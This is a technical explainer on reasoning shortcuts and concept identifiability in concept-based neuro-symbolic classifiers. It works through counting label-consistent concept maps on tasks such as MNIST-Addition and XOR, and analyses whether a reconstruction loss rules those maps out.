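# Identifiability of latent concepts and reasoning shortcuts in concept-based models

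## What a concept-based model learns and when its concepts are right

A concept-based model is a classifier that works in two steps. First, a neural network called the concept extractor maps the input to values of a few named properties, the concepts. An inference layer then computes the label from those values alone. Given a photograph of a room, the extractor might output values for "bed", "lamp" and "indoor", and the inference layer would turn these into the label "bedroom".

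People build classifiers this way so that they can read the middle step. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than a hundred works on concept bottleneck models, a large family of such classifiers. According to the survey, a user can see which concepts led to a prediction, overwrite a wrong concept and get a corrected label without retraining, and tell an error of perception from an error of reasoning. All of this requires the output named "bed" to track beds. Many training sets contain labels but no concept values, so the concepts are latent, and training determines them only indirectly, through the labels. The labels are sometimes enough to get the concepts right, but often they aren't, and a model can then predict every label correctly from concepts that mean something other than their names.

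### Two digits and their sum

The standard small example is MNIST-Addition, which Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) used in *DeepProbLog* to demonstrate a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. The model receives two images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and has to output the sum of the digits. Each training example includes the correct sum but doesn't label the individual digits. *DeepProofLog* (2025), a paper on a later system, gives the usual training set size as 30,000 pairs of single digits, with each of the 60,000 training images used once.

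The concept extractor here is a digit classifier, which outputs ten probabilities for each image. The inference layer is the rule of addition. It computes the probability that the sum is 3 by adding the probabilities of the four digit pairs that make 3, namely (0,3), (1,2), (2,1) and (3,0). When 3 is the correct label, training adjusts the network to raise the logarithm of this total. The loss depends only on the total, so if the images show a 1 and a 2, it is the same whether the extractor puts its probability on (1,2) or on (0,3). Only other training pairs in which the same digits appear can steer the extractor towards (1,2).

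In this example, a programmer wrote the addition rule before training started. A logical or arithmetic rule supplied this way is called knowledge, and models that use one belong to neuro-symbolic AI. A model can instead learn the inference layer from the same data as the extractor. Concept bottleneck models usually do this, often with a linear layer, as Knab and colleagues note. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) treats both cases as a pair of functions, one from inputs to concepts and one from concepts to labels. Supplying knowledge fixes the second function.

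Neuro-symbolic systems make logical rules differentiable in different ways. Some use probabilities, some use fuzzy degrees of truth, and some only add a penalty for breaking the rule. In their overview of the field, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out that the main designs all produce the same label once the extractor puts all its probability on a single combination of concepts. Much of what can go wrong with the concepts therefore comes from the task, and switching to a different system will not fix it.

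### Where the data comes from

We can only call a concept wrong if we have something to compare it with. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) provide this by assuming that each example is generated from ground-truth concepts, written g, and a style. In MNIST-Addition, the ground-truth concepts are the two digits. Style covers whatever else varies in the input, such as handwriting. The concepts and style together produce the image, but the label depends only on the concepts.

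The analysis also requires that each image determine its concepts unambiguously, so that a good enough extractor could in principle recover them, and that each combination of concepts have exactly one correct label. Both assumptions nearly hold when the images are handwritten digits and the label is their sum. The 2026 overview lists a simplified driving task as also satisfying them. That seems doubtful for real dashcam footage, where a parked van can completely hide a pedestrian.

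We can now describe the extractor without referring to pixels. Averaging its output over all images that share the ground-truth concepts g gives a function of g alone, the concept map α. If the extractor is perfect, α(g) = g for every g. If it outputs 7 whenever it receives an image of a 1, then α sends 1 to 7. A concept map is label-consistent if β*(α(g)) = β*(g) for every combination g that occurs in the training data, where β* is the correct rule from concepts to labels. When the task is adding digits, this means that the predicted digits have the correct sum even if some of them are wrong.

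The support of the training data is the set of combinations that occur in it, and it has little to do with the number of images. The 2026 overview gives a small example. Suppose the training set contains only a 4 with a 5, labelled 9, and a 3 with a 2, labelled 5, and that one digit classifier handles each image separately. The correct reading fits these labels, but so does a classifier that maps 2 to 4, 3 to 1, 4 to 3 and 5 to 6, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Both would still fit after adding a million images of the same two combinations in different handwriting. Adding two new combinations would leave only the correct reading. A pair of 5s labelled 10 forces 5 to map to 5, and a 5 with a 3, labelled 8, then forces 3 to map to 3. With those two fixed, the original examples force 4 to map to 4 and 2 to map to 2.

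The most direct way to make a model learn the right concepts is concept supervision, which means training it with labels for the concepts themselves. Here, that would mean telling the model which digit each image shows. In most applications, producing these labels is the expensive part.

### Reasoning shortcuts

In one example, a car must decide from a dashcam image whether to stop or go. Its concepts include "red light" and "pedestrian", and its knowledge is the rule that it stops if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The training images are labelled "stop" or "go". The extractor could learn a "red light" output that switches on for both red lights and pedestrians, and a "pedestrian" output that never switches on. The car's decisions would still all be correct. Both papers led by Marconato then consider the same extractor in an ambulance, whose knowledge includes an exception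 that lets it pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road.

| Scene | Learned "red light" | Learned "pedestrian" | Car | Ambulance in an emergency | Correct for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | off | off | go | go | go |
| Red light | on | off | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | on | off | stop | go | stop |
| Red light and pedestrian | on | off | stop | go | stop |

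The ambulance drives at pedestrians, although its new rule is correct and the extractor has not changed.

This concept map is a reasoning shortcut because, with the knowledge fixed, it is consistent with the labels but is not the identity. It causes harm when someone relies on the concepts and not just the labels. If asked why it stopped for a pedestrian, the car would report a red light. An engineer trying to prove formally that the car always stops for pedestrians would be proving a statement about a pedestrian output that never turns on. The shortcut does no harm if the car only has to make stop-or-go decisions under the original rule and in the original conditions, as the 2026 overview states explicitly.

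Label accuracy cannot reveal the problem, because the faulty extractor and the correct one lead to the same label in every row of the table. More data would not help either, because the four rows already contain every combination of the two concepts. The ambiguity comes from the "or" in the rule, which gives the same label for a red light as for a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues state the general result in the 2026 overview: if the rule gives the same label to several combinations of concepts, and the extractor can learn any function, then at least one incorrect extractor also fits the labels perfectly, even with infinite data.

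Models often learn a shortcut when one exists, but not always. Marconato and colleagues (2023) trained three neuro-symbolic systems on a version of MNIST-Addition that contained all hundred digit pairs, and kept only the runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of those runs, depending on the system, had learned a shortcut. These shortcuts were possible because the extractors could map any pair of digits to any other pair. A single classifier applied to each image separately has no shortcut on this full dataset.

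They also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Trained on action labels alone, it had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 71.4 out of 100 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. With concept supervision added, the scores were 68.2 and 60.5. These are not shortcuts in the strict sense, because the models are far from fitting the labels perfectly. The dataset's concept annotations are also patchy. Still, anyone choosing between the two models by action score would have picked the one with much worse concepts.

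### What would count as success

Concepts are identifiable if every model that reaches the optimum of the training objective must recover them. A perfect fit to the labels is then evidence that the concepts are right too. When concepts aren't identifiable, training the same code on the same data with different random seeds can produce models that predict the labels equally well but learn different concepts.

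Identifiability is a claim about the optimum, usually with unlimited data. It does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach that optimum, so a half-trained network can have bad concepts even on a task where the optimum is unique. Training can also find the right concepts by chance where nothing guarantees them, but the engineer could not tell from the labels that this had happened.

The meaning of "the same concepts" depends on the inference layer. When the knowledge is given, α must be the identity map, α(g) = g, because the rule refers to each concept by name. Suppose the extractor detects red lights and pedestrians perfectly but swaps the two outputs. The car still stops correctly, but the ambulance is still dangerous, so the swap counts as a shortcut. The definition in the 2026 overview also requires the equation to hold for combinations outside the support, so an extractor that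 is right on every combination in the training data but wrong on a new one has learned a shortcut.

When the inference layer is learned, the identity is too much to ask. No rule fixed in advance says which output should be the pedestrian, or that the digit 3 should appear as the value 3. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore ask for intended semantics. Let π be a reordering of the concepts, and let ψ rename the values of each concept separately and one-to-one. A model has the intended semantics if, for some such π and ψ,

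α(g) = ψ(π(g)) and β(c) = β*(π⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))),

where β is the learned inference layer. The extractor may shuffle and rename, so long as the inference layer undoes both before applying the correct rule. Take an extractor for MNIST-Addition that outputs 9 minus each digit, with the two images in reverse order. If the learned layer computes 18 − c₁ − c₂, the model gives the right sum for every pair of digits, including pairs it never met in training. With the ordinary addition rule fixed in advance, the same extractor would be useless, since two zeros would add up to 18. (A model that fits all the training labels but lacks the intended semantics has a joint reasoning shortcut.)

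The drawback of the looser standard is that the learned concepts are anonymous, so someone has to work out afterwards which is which, typically by comparing them with annotated examples. If the model has the intended semantics, a standard matching algorithm recovers the correspondence exactly. Renaming cannot fix a model in which one learned concept mixes two ground-truth concepts, or one learned value stands for several true ones.

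### Why reconstruction looks promising

The labels contain too little information to determine the concepts. A hundred digit pairs, for instance, give only nineteen sums. The images contain far more information, so an obvious approach is to make the model use it.

The usual tool is an autoencoder, which combines two networks, an encoder that turns the input into a short code and a decoder that approximately rebuilds the input from that code. Training penalises the difference between the original and the rebuilt version, so the code has to retain the information needed to rebuild the input. In a concept-based model, the concept extractor becomes part of the encoder, which also outputs a style code for features such as handwriting. The decoder receives both the concepts and the style code. Training then minimises the sum of the rebuilding penalty, called the reconstruction loss, and the label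 loss.

The two-example training set from before shows the appeal of a reconstruction loss. Besides the correct reading and the wrong one already given, a third reading fits, which maps 2 to 4, 3 to 1, 4 to 5 and 5 to 4. The sums are then 5 + 4 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. This is concept collapse, in which several ground-truth values map to one learned value, here 2 and 5 to the value 4. A decoder that receives a 4 would sometimes have to draw a 2 and sometimes a 5. Unless the style code reveals the digit, the decoder will often draw the wrong one, and the reconstruction loss will be high. This extra constraint requires no annotation, which is why a practitioner might try it first. However, the earlier wrong reading gives each of the four digits its own value, and a decoder can learn to draw a 2 from the value 4 as easily as from the value 2.

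Reconstruction is one of several decisions, which can sensibly be ordered roughly by the effort they take. Counting the shortcuts comes first, since it needs only the rule, the possible concept values and the support, and can be done before any training. If the identity is the only label-consistent map, training on labels is enough in principle. If there are others, the next step is to choose the loss, and adding a reconstruction term takes computing time but no annotation. After that comes restricting the model, for example by processing each object separately or by adding a second task that uses the same concepts. Concept labels are better left until it is clear which confusions remain, so that annotators can focus on those. Testing needs more than label accuracy. It can use held-out examples with concept labels or, where there are none, compare the concepts of several models trained separately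 to the same accuracy. If those models disagree, at least some of them are wrong, but even if they agree, they may all have learned the same shortcut.

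## Counting the shortcuts a task allows before training

An engineer can count a task's shortcuts before training by counting wrong concept maps rather than wrong networks, since a network's weights can take infinitely many values. A concept map is a table with one row for each combination of ground-truth concepts, so for a pair of digits it has a hundred rows.

### Replacing the network with a table

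In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proved a lemma that lets us study the table instead of the network. It relies on the assumptions from the previous section, that each image determines its concepts and each combination of concepts has one correct label. Under these assumptions, an extractor leads to the right label on every training image exactly when its concept map leads to the right label for every combination in the support. This is because each row of the table averages the extractor's output over all images of one combination, and an average of probabilities can equal 1 only if practically all of them equal 1. If the model mislabelled just the slanted 7s, the rows containing a 7 would give the correct label a probability below 1.

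The lemma also covers deterministic maps, which put all the probability in each row on a single combination. Each corresponds to exactly one way of assigning combinations to the training images, because the extractor must output the same combination for every image of a given g, regardless of handwriting. Two networks with different weights but the same table therefore count as one solution.

### The counting theorem

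The theorem goes through every candidate map and counts those that fit the labels:

N = Σ over α in A of 1[β*(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support]

Here A is the set of deterministic maps that the extractor can learn. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. The identity always satisfies the condition, so N is at least 1, and the number of shortcuts is N − 1. The 2023 paper gives a formula for N and the 2026 overview gives one for N − 1, so a published figure could refer to either.

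There is a closed form if the support is full, meaning that every combination occurs in the training data, and the extractor can learn any map at all. Take a label y that n_y different combinations share. A label-consistent map has to send each of these combinations to one of the same n_y combinations, because any other destination would give a different label. Each of the n_y rows therefore has n_y options, and the choice in one row does not restrict the others, so there are n_y to the power n_y ways to fill them in. Multiplying over the labels gives

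N = ∏ over y of n_y^(n_y).

This product equals 1 only if each label comes from a single combination. A label with two combinations contributes a factor of 4, one with four contributes 256, and one with ten contributes ten billion.

Marconato and colleagues apply the formula to a small task called XOR. The ground-truth concepts are three bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The combinations 000, 011, 101 and 110 have label 0, and the other four have label 1. So

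N = 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536.

One of these maps is the identity, and the other 65,535 are shortcuts. There are 8⁸ maps from eight combinations to eight combinations, about 16.8 million, so the labels rule out all but one in 256.

As in the stop-or-go example, the data are exhaustive, so no further example could rule out another map. Marconato and colleagues also removed any difficulty of perception by giving the networks the three true bits as input, which the networks only had to pass on. They tested the same three systems as on MNIST-Addition: DeepProbLog, the semantic loss (a penalty for concepts that break the rule) and Logic Tensor Networks (a system based on fuzzy logic). They again kept only models with an almost perfect fit. All 90 of these models, 30 per system, had learned a shortcut.

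For the full MNIST-Addition dataset, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ label-consistent maps if the extractor processes both images together. For the driving dataset BDD-OIA, the paper's formula gives about 10⁹⁰³. This figure comes from counting separately within three groups of concepts, those for driving on or stopping, for turning left and for turning right, so it leaves out any map that confuses concepts from different groups.

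### The four causes

Marconato and colleagues use the general formula to identify four causes of shortcuts: the knowledge, the support, the training objective and the architecture of the extractor. The table shows where each enters the formula and how one change to the XOR task would affect N.

| Cause | Place in the formula | Change to the XOR task | N after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | the rule β* | the label is the number of 1s | 729 |
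| Support | the combinations g that the condition covers | 111 never occurs in training | 131,072 |
| Training objective | the condition in the bracket | a reconstruction loss | 576 |
| Extractor architecture | the set A | one bit classifier handles all three positions | 1 |

The first change helps because the labels become more informative. One combination has no 1s, three have one, three have two and one has three, which gives 3³ × 3³ = 729. Leaving out 111 under the original rule doubles the count, since that row can now take any of eight values instead of four. If a combination is missing, an unrestricted extractor always has shortcuts, even under a rule that gives every combination its own label, because the training data don't constrain the missing row.

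The training objective enters the formula through the bracket, which contains only a condition on labels because the loss depends only on labels. Each new loss term adds a condition, and so do concept labels. For example, labelling all three bits for one of the eight combinations would divide the original count by four.

When the model also has to learn the inference layer, both the layer and the concept map can vary. Bortolotti and colleagues count the pairs of a map and an inference layer that fit the labels, then subtract those with the intended semantics. For XOR, an inference layer that assigns label 1 to m of the eight learned combinations leaves m⁴(8 − m)⁴ maps that fit. Adding this up over all possible layers gives 11,457,152 pairs. Only 48 of them have the intended semantics, one for each combination of the six orders of the bits and the eight ways to flip them.

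### Extractors that hedge

The theorem counts only deterministic maps, but real extractors output probabilities. An extractor may also treat upright and slanted digits differently, which makes a row of its table a mixture even if the extractor assigns probability 1 to one concept value for every image.

Suppose two maps both fit the labels, and an extractor follows one with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. If the inference layer adds probabilities, as it does in DeepProbLog, the correct label still gets probability 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. A task with even one deterministic shortcut therefore has infinitely many probabilistic ones, at least in principle, since an extractor can mix the shortcut with the identity map in any proportion.

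Some systems cannot use all of these mixtures. DeepProbLog predicts each concept independently, so it cannot put half its probability on (0,3) and half on (1,2). If the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second equally likely to be 3 or 2, then (0,2) and (1,3) also get a quarter of the probability each, and the correct sum of 3 gets only half. Logic Tensor Networks also fit mixtures less well, because they score "A or B" as a + b − ab, which equals 1 if either is fully true but only 0.75 if both are true to degree 0.5.

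Bortolotti and colleagues proved the converse, that a task without deterministic shortcuts has no probabilistic ones either, for inference layers with a property they call extremality. If the extractor divides its probability between two combinations that lead to different labels, the layer's confidence in its top label must be lower than the higher of the two confidences it would have on the combinations alone. A layer that adds up the probabilities of the combinations behind each label meets this condition. For example, if half the probability is on (0,1) and half on (0,2), the sums 1 and 2 get one half each. A layer that picked the most probable combination and gave its label a probability of 1 would violate the condition, and an extractor could then put 40% of its probability on a wrong combination without increasing the loss.

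When the knowledge is given and the lemma's two assumptions hold, the concepts are identifiable if the inference layer satisfies extremality and there are no deterministic shortcuts. Every model that reaches the maximum likelihood then has the identity as its concept map. According to the 2026 overview, extremality holds for systems based on probabilistic logic, for the semantic loss, and for Logic Tensor Networks with the usual fuzzy operators, so for these systems it is enough to check the deterministic maps.

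### Counting on a real task

The closed form no longer applies when combinations are missing or the architecture restricts the extractor. On a small task one can still count by solving equations. MNIST-EvenOdd is a version of MNIST-Addition with only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, in which even digits occur only with even digits and odd digits only with odd ones. A single digit classifier handles each image. The pairs of even digits give four equations:

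α(0) + α(6) = 6, α(2) + α(8) = 10, α(4) + α(6) = 10, α(4) + α(8) = 12.

If α(6) = t, then α(0) = 6 − t, α(4) = 10 − t, α(8) = t + 2 and α(2) = 8 − t. All five values lie between 0 and 9 only if t is between 1 and 6, so there are six solutions. The odd digits independently have six solutions too, so N = 36, of which 35 are shortcuts. The appendix to the 2023 paper gives 7 × 7 = 49 for this task because it excludes one valid value of α(8) and includes two invalid ones.

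It is safer to leave this to a model counter, a program that counts the ways to satisfy a logical formula. We describe the map with true-or-false variables, one for each pairing of a ground-truth combination with a possible output. The formula requires that every combination have exactly one output and that the outputs for combinations in the support give the right labels. It can also include constraints from the architecture, such as a digit getting the same reading wherever it appears. Each way to satisfy the formula is one label-consistent map, so the count is N.

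The benchmark suite rsbench, which Bortolotti and several of the same co-authors published in 2024, includes a shortcut counter. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino explain in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) that this counter is approximate and generates every possible combination of ground-truth concepts before encoding the problem as a logical formula. That is feasible for small digit tasks, but the suite's Kandinsky task has 18 concepts with three values each, or about 387 million combinations.

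Takemura and colleagues instead used a small set of constraints. They wrote the rule and a few examples as a program in answer set programming, a form of logic programming whose solvers can list all solutions. They ran the solver on eight rsbench tasks, first allowing any map and then only one-to-one maps, and stopped each run at 10,000 solutions.

| Task | Shortcuts among all maps | Shortcuts among one-to-one maps |
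|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 0 |
| Kandinsky (8 of 18 concepts) | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| CLE4EVR | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

Every run took less than 0.6 seconds. The count of 35 for MNIST-EvenOdd matches the hand solution above, and the only one-to-one shortcut adds 5 to every digit below 5 and subtracts 5 from the rest. In the digit tasks, the maps act on single values, as though the same classifier processed each image or bit. The count of 1 for MNIST-XOR is therefore not comparable with the 65,535 shortcuts of an extractor that can map whole combinations of bits arbitrarily.

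A zero in the last column means only that a task has no shortcuts among one-to-one maps. Takemura and colleagues call such tasks shortcut-free, but training on labels does not force a map to be one-to-one. In MNIST-Half, for example, the four sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, and a classifier that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets all of them right. The middle column is therefore the relevant one for a model trained on labels alone.

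The last four rows have a different weakness because their constraints come from two to eight artificial examples per task. Adding the real training data could only remove maps, so a completed count such as 5,759 is an upper bound on the full task's count. A count that stopped at 10,000 gives neither an upper nor a lower bound for the full task.

The paper also examines a quick manual check, swapping two concept values to see whether the labels still fit. If they do, the task has a shortcut, but some tasks have shortcuts even though no such swap fits. The paper's counterexample has three values, and each output must be one more than the previous output, modulo 3. Swapping any two values breaks this rule, but replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 all at once preserves it.

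Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task has any one-to-one shortcut is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary logical formula has a solution, and that counting the shortcuts is as hard as counting the solutions. So no method is likely to be efficient in the worst case. In practice, though, it is often enough to know whether any such shortcut exists, and the solver can stop as soon as it finds one alternative map.

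They also propose a way to repair a task. When the solver finds a wrong map, the procedure picks an output on which that map is wrong, fixes it to the right value, which amounts to adding a concept label, and repeats. The four digit tasks needed one or two such constraints. BDD-OIA needed 21, one for every output, which is full concept supervision. On SDD-OIA and CLE4EVR the procedure had not finished after 100 rounds. This is odd because each round fixes a different output, so 21 rounds should be enough for SDD-OIA and eight for CLE4EVR. The programs for these two tasks probably don't match the definitions in the paper, and I would treat their counts with caution.

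### Where the assumptions can fail

The count comes out the same whether or not the images and labels behave as the theory requires.

When a van hides a pedestrian, as in the earlier example, the same image can come from two combinations with different correct labels. No extractor can fit every label, and the lemma that links networks to tables no longer applies. Problems also arise when one combination can have several labels. Suppose drivers stop at 60% of amber lights, and the knowledge permits both stopping and going at amber but requires stopping at red. Marconato and colleagues set up DeepProbLog to split its probability evenly among the permitted labels, so an extractor that correctly outputs "amber" predicts stopping with probability 0.5. One that outputs "amber" with probability 0.8 and "red" with probability 0.2 predicts stopping with probability 0.6 and fits the data better. Marconato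 and colleagues prove that in such cases the only optima may be mixtures of maps that are not optimal by themselves, so checking only deterministic maps would miss them.

The count also assumes that the learned concepts have the same vocabulary as the ground-truth ones. If cars in the training data stop for cyclists but the concept list has no entry for cyclists, predicting the listed concepts correctly gives the wrong label whenever a cyclist is the only reason to stop. The model can get the label right by predicting "pedestrian" for cyclists. The count misses this shortcut because it covers only the listed concepts.

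A small annotated sample can reveal some of these problems before training. If two annotators often disagree about a concept, the images may not determine it. If scenes with identical annotations have different labels, either the concept list is incomplete or the rule does not fully determine the label.

Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem concerns models that fit the labels perfectly, and N does not measure how likely training is to end in a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues trained a single digit classifier on three pairs, 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3. Only one shortcut fits these sums, and it gets every digit wrong, mapping 0 to 1, 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and 3 to 4. Over ten runs with the semantic loss, the average F1 score was 99.5 out of 100 on the sums and 0.0 on the digits. When they replaced the sums with products, the task had at least seven shortcuts, but the average score on the digits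 rose to 76.1.

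## Adding a reconstruction loss when the knowledge is given

A reconstruction loss can rule out shortcuts in which concepts collapse, but not shortcuts that exchange one combination of concepts for another. It rules out collapse only if the model keeps concepts and style separate, which the loss does not enforce.

### The loss and what its optimum requires

Let c be the concepts that the extractor outputs for an image x, and z the style code, a list of real numbers. From these the decoder computes a probability distribution over images. The reconstruction loss is

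R(x) = −E[log p(x | c, z)],

where E averages over values of c and z drawn from the extractor's output for x. For black-and-white digits, the decoder can output the probability that each pixel is white, and log p(x | c, z) is then the sum of the log probabilities of the actual pixels. Training minimises

−log p(y | x) + η R(x),

where the first term is the usual label loss under the fixed rule and η sets the weight of the reconstruction.

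In Proposition 6 of *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues work out which concept maps minimise R. They assume, as before, that each image determines its concepts. They also assume that c depends only on the ground-truth concepts g and z only on the style s, and that the decoder keeps the two apart in the same way. The average loss then splits into two parts:

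E[R] = −E[log p(g | c)] − E[log p(s | z)].

The first part reaches zero only if the decoder can recover g from c with certainty. If the extractor outputs the same c for two different combinations, the decoder cannot give both of them probability 1. When the two are equally common, the best it can do is give each a probability of one half, and this part of the loss is then log 2, or about 0.69, for every image of either combination. A decoder that predicts each pixel separately has an even higher loss, because it produces a blur of both. So at the optimum α is one-to-one on the support, meaning α(g) ≠ α(g′) for any two different combinations in it.

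A one-to-one map need not be the identity. The loss compares the rebuilt image with the original, not c with g. If the extractor consistently swaps two combinations, the decoder can learn to swap them back.

In the car example from the first section, three of the four scenes have the label "stop", so an unrestricted extractor has 3³ = 27 label-consistent maps. One of them is the shortcut that reports a red light in all three "stop" scenes. Reconstruction removes it, because the decoder would receive the same concepts for all three scenes and could not determine whether to draw a light, a pedestrian or both. Six maps remain, one for each permutation of the three scenes. One of these swaps the outputs "red light" and "pedestrian". The decoder can still reconstruct every image by drawing a pedestrian whenever "red light" is on, but the ambulance still drives at pedestrians because the concepts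 are swapped.

### How far the count falls

The same argument gives a closed form when every combination occurs in training and the extractor can learn any map. Take a label that n_y combinations share. The first of them can go to any of the n_y, the next to any of the remaining n_y − 1, and so on, so the factor n_y^(n_y) from the labels-only formula becomes n_y!:

N = ∏ over y of n_y!

| Task, with an unrestricted extractor | Maps that fit the labels | Maps that also allow perfect reconstruction |
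|---|---|---|
| Stop or go | 27 | 6 |
| XOR of three bits | 65,536 | 576 |
| MNIST-Addition, all 100 pairs | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ | about 10⁴⁹ |
| BDD-OIA | about 10⁹⁰³ | more than 10⁷²⁹ |

Reconstruction produces enormous reductions, but for an unrestricted extractor on full data it never makes the concepts identifiable unless the labels alone already do. This is because n! equals 1 only when n is 1 (or 0, when there are no combinations), so the last column can contain a 1 only where the middle column does.

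XOR has 4! × 4! = 576 maps because the four combinations that share a label can be reordered freely, and there are two labels. For example, one map exchanges 000 and 011 and leaves the other six combinations alone. The extractor then outputs 011 when the true bits are 000, and the parity is still correct. Only 24 of the 576 maps keep the three bits separate, by reordering them and flipping an even number of them. In the other 552, at least one output depends on more than one bit.

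In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) trained a model on this task. One small network turned the three true bits into concepts, DeepProbLog applied the parity rule, and a second small network rebuilt the bits from the concepts. The decoder received only the concepts, with no style code, and the model used no images. They show a trained model that predicted the labels correctly and rebuilt its input but still had the wrong concepts. This is one example, so it doesn't measure how often training fails this way, but neither perception nor style could have caused the error.

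Reconstruction can also slightly reduce the number of concept labels needed. In the short paper, Marconato and colleagues show that labelling ν of the n combinations behind a label reduces n! to (n − ν)!. Labelling three of four combinations therefore determines the fourth, because only one value is left for it. For XOR, the engineer would need labels for six of the eight combinations, instead of all eight without reconstruction. Combinations that never occur in training remain as unrestricted as before.

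### When the style code carries the concepts

All these counts rely on the assumption that concepts and style stay separate. In symbols, the extractor must satisfy

p(c, z | g, s) = p(c | g) p(z | s),

and the decoder must recover g from c alone and s from z alone. Nothing in the loss enforces this. The loss is low whenever c and z together contain enough to rebuild the image, regardless of which of them contains the digit.

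One wrong reading from the first section maps both 2 and 5 to the value 4. If one number in the style code is 0 for images of a 2 and 1 for images of a 5, the decoder can learn to draw a 2 from the value 4 with a 0, and a 5 from the value 4 with a 1. The model then reconstructs the images perfectly and gets the sums right, but it still collapses 2 and 5 into one value.

In the extreme case, z holds a complete description of the image and the decoder ignores c. The reconstruction loss then does not restrict the concepts, and the count for XOR rises from 576 back to 65,536. Training may well drift towards such a solution, because no label constrains the continuous numbers in z, while each change to c also affects the predicted label.

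Shrinking the style code z, or penalizing the amount of information in it, discourages the model from storing the digit there. A digit takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so any code large enough for handwriting can also hold the digit. But if space in z is scarce, the model can describe the handwriting more precisely by encoding the digit in c instead.

Too little space causes the opposite problem, in which the concepts encode style. Suppose the training data contain a 2 with an 8 but never two 5s, and that the extractor processes both images together. It can output (2, 8) when the writing is upright and (5, 5) when it is slanted. Both pairs sum to 10, and the decoder can reconstruct the slant from the concepts. A classifier that processes each image separately can't do this if slanted and upright digits occur together, because its output for a slanted 2 must also give the right sum with an upright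 8.

Engineers can check for a leak without annotation by having the decoder combine the concepts from an image of a 3 with the style code from an image of a 7. If the decoder produces a 3 in the handwriting of the 7, the style code is probably clean. If it produces a 7, the style code carries the digit. Engineers have to compare the output with the actual digit in the first image, not with the extractor's value for it, because a model that has swapped its digits can still pass this test.

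A related gap appears in some models that have no separate style code. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, train groups of game-playing agents that make decisions through learned concepts, with no rule fixed in advance. To stop the concepts from collapsing, they add a reconstruction loss, which requires a decoder to predict an agent's observation from its concept embeddings. Each embedding is an average of a "present" vector and an "absent" vector, weighted by the probability of the concept. However, the network computes both vectors from the agent's own history, so the embedding could carry the observation even if the probability were the same in every situation. A low reconstruction loss therefore shows that the embeddings are informative, but not that the probabilities mean anything.

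### MNIST-EvenOdd by hand

MNIST-EvenOdd is an example of what reconstruction can rule out when the extractor is already restricted. With one digit classifier for both images, 36 maps fit the labels, because each of six ways to read the even digits can be combined with each of six ways to read the odd digits.

The table lists the six even readings by the value of t = α(6):

| t = α(6) | α(0) | α(2) | α(4) | α(8) | Digits that share a value |
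|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 3 | none |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 0 and 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 and 6; 2 and 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 and 6; 4 and 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 and 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | none |

The odd digits occur in the pairs 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9. If α(1) = u, then α(3) = u + 2, α(5) = 6 − u, α(7) = 8 − u and α(9) = 10 − u, again with u from 1 to 6. The correct reading is u = 1, and only u = 1 and u = 6 give each of the five odd digits a different value.

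In the appendix to *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues count seven solutions per side instead of six. They leave out the valid solution with α(8) = 3, which is in the first row of the table. This omission matters here because that solution remains possible after adding the reconstruction loss.

Now suppose a decoder rebuilds each digit image from its own concept value, with a clean style code. All ten digits then need different values, which leaves t = 1 or 6 and u = 1 or 6. Two of the four combinations fail because they give the even and odd digits the same values. With t = 1 and u = 1, for example, both 0 and 5 become 5. The two remaining maps are the identity (t = 6, u = 1) and a swap of even and odd digits (t = 1, u = 6). The swap is the one-to-one shortcut that Takemura and colleagues found with their constraint solver.

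The swap gets every digit wrong but all the sums right, because each training pair has exactly one digit below 5, which goes up by 5 while the other goes down by 5.

Reconstruction reduces the 36 maps to two, but the remaining shortcut is as bad as any of the others. In principle, it could be removed by a label for any single digit or by a new training pair with two small digits, such as 0 + 2, for which the swap predicts 12. Without the reconstruction loss, the same pair would fix only the even digits and leave all six readings of the odd digits possible. With the loss, the odd digits cannot share the values 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 with the correctly read even digits, so they can take only their own values.

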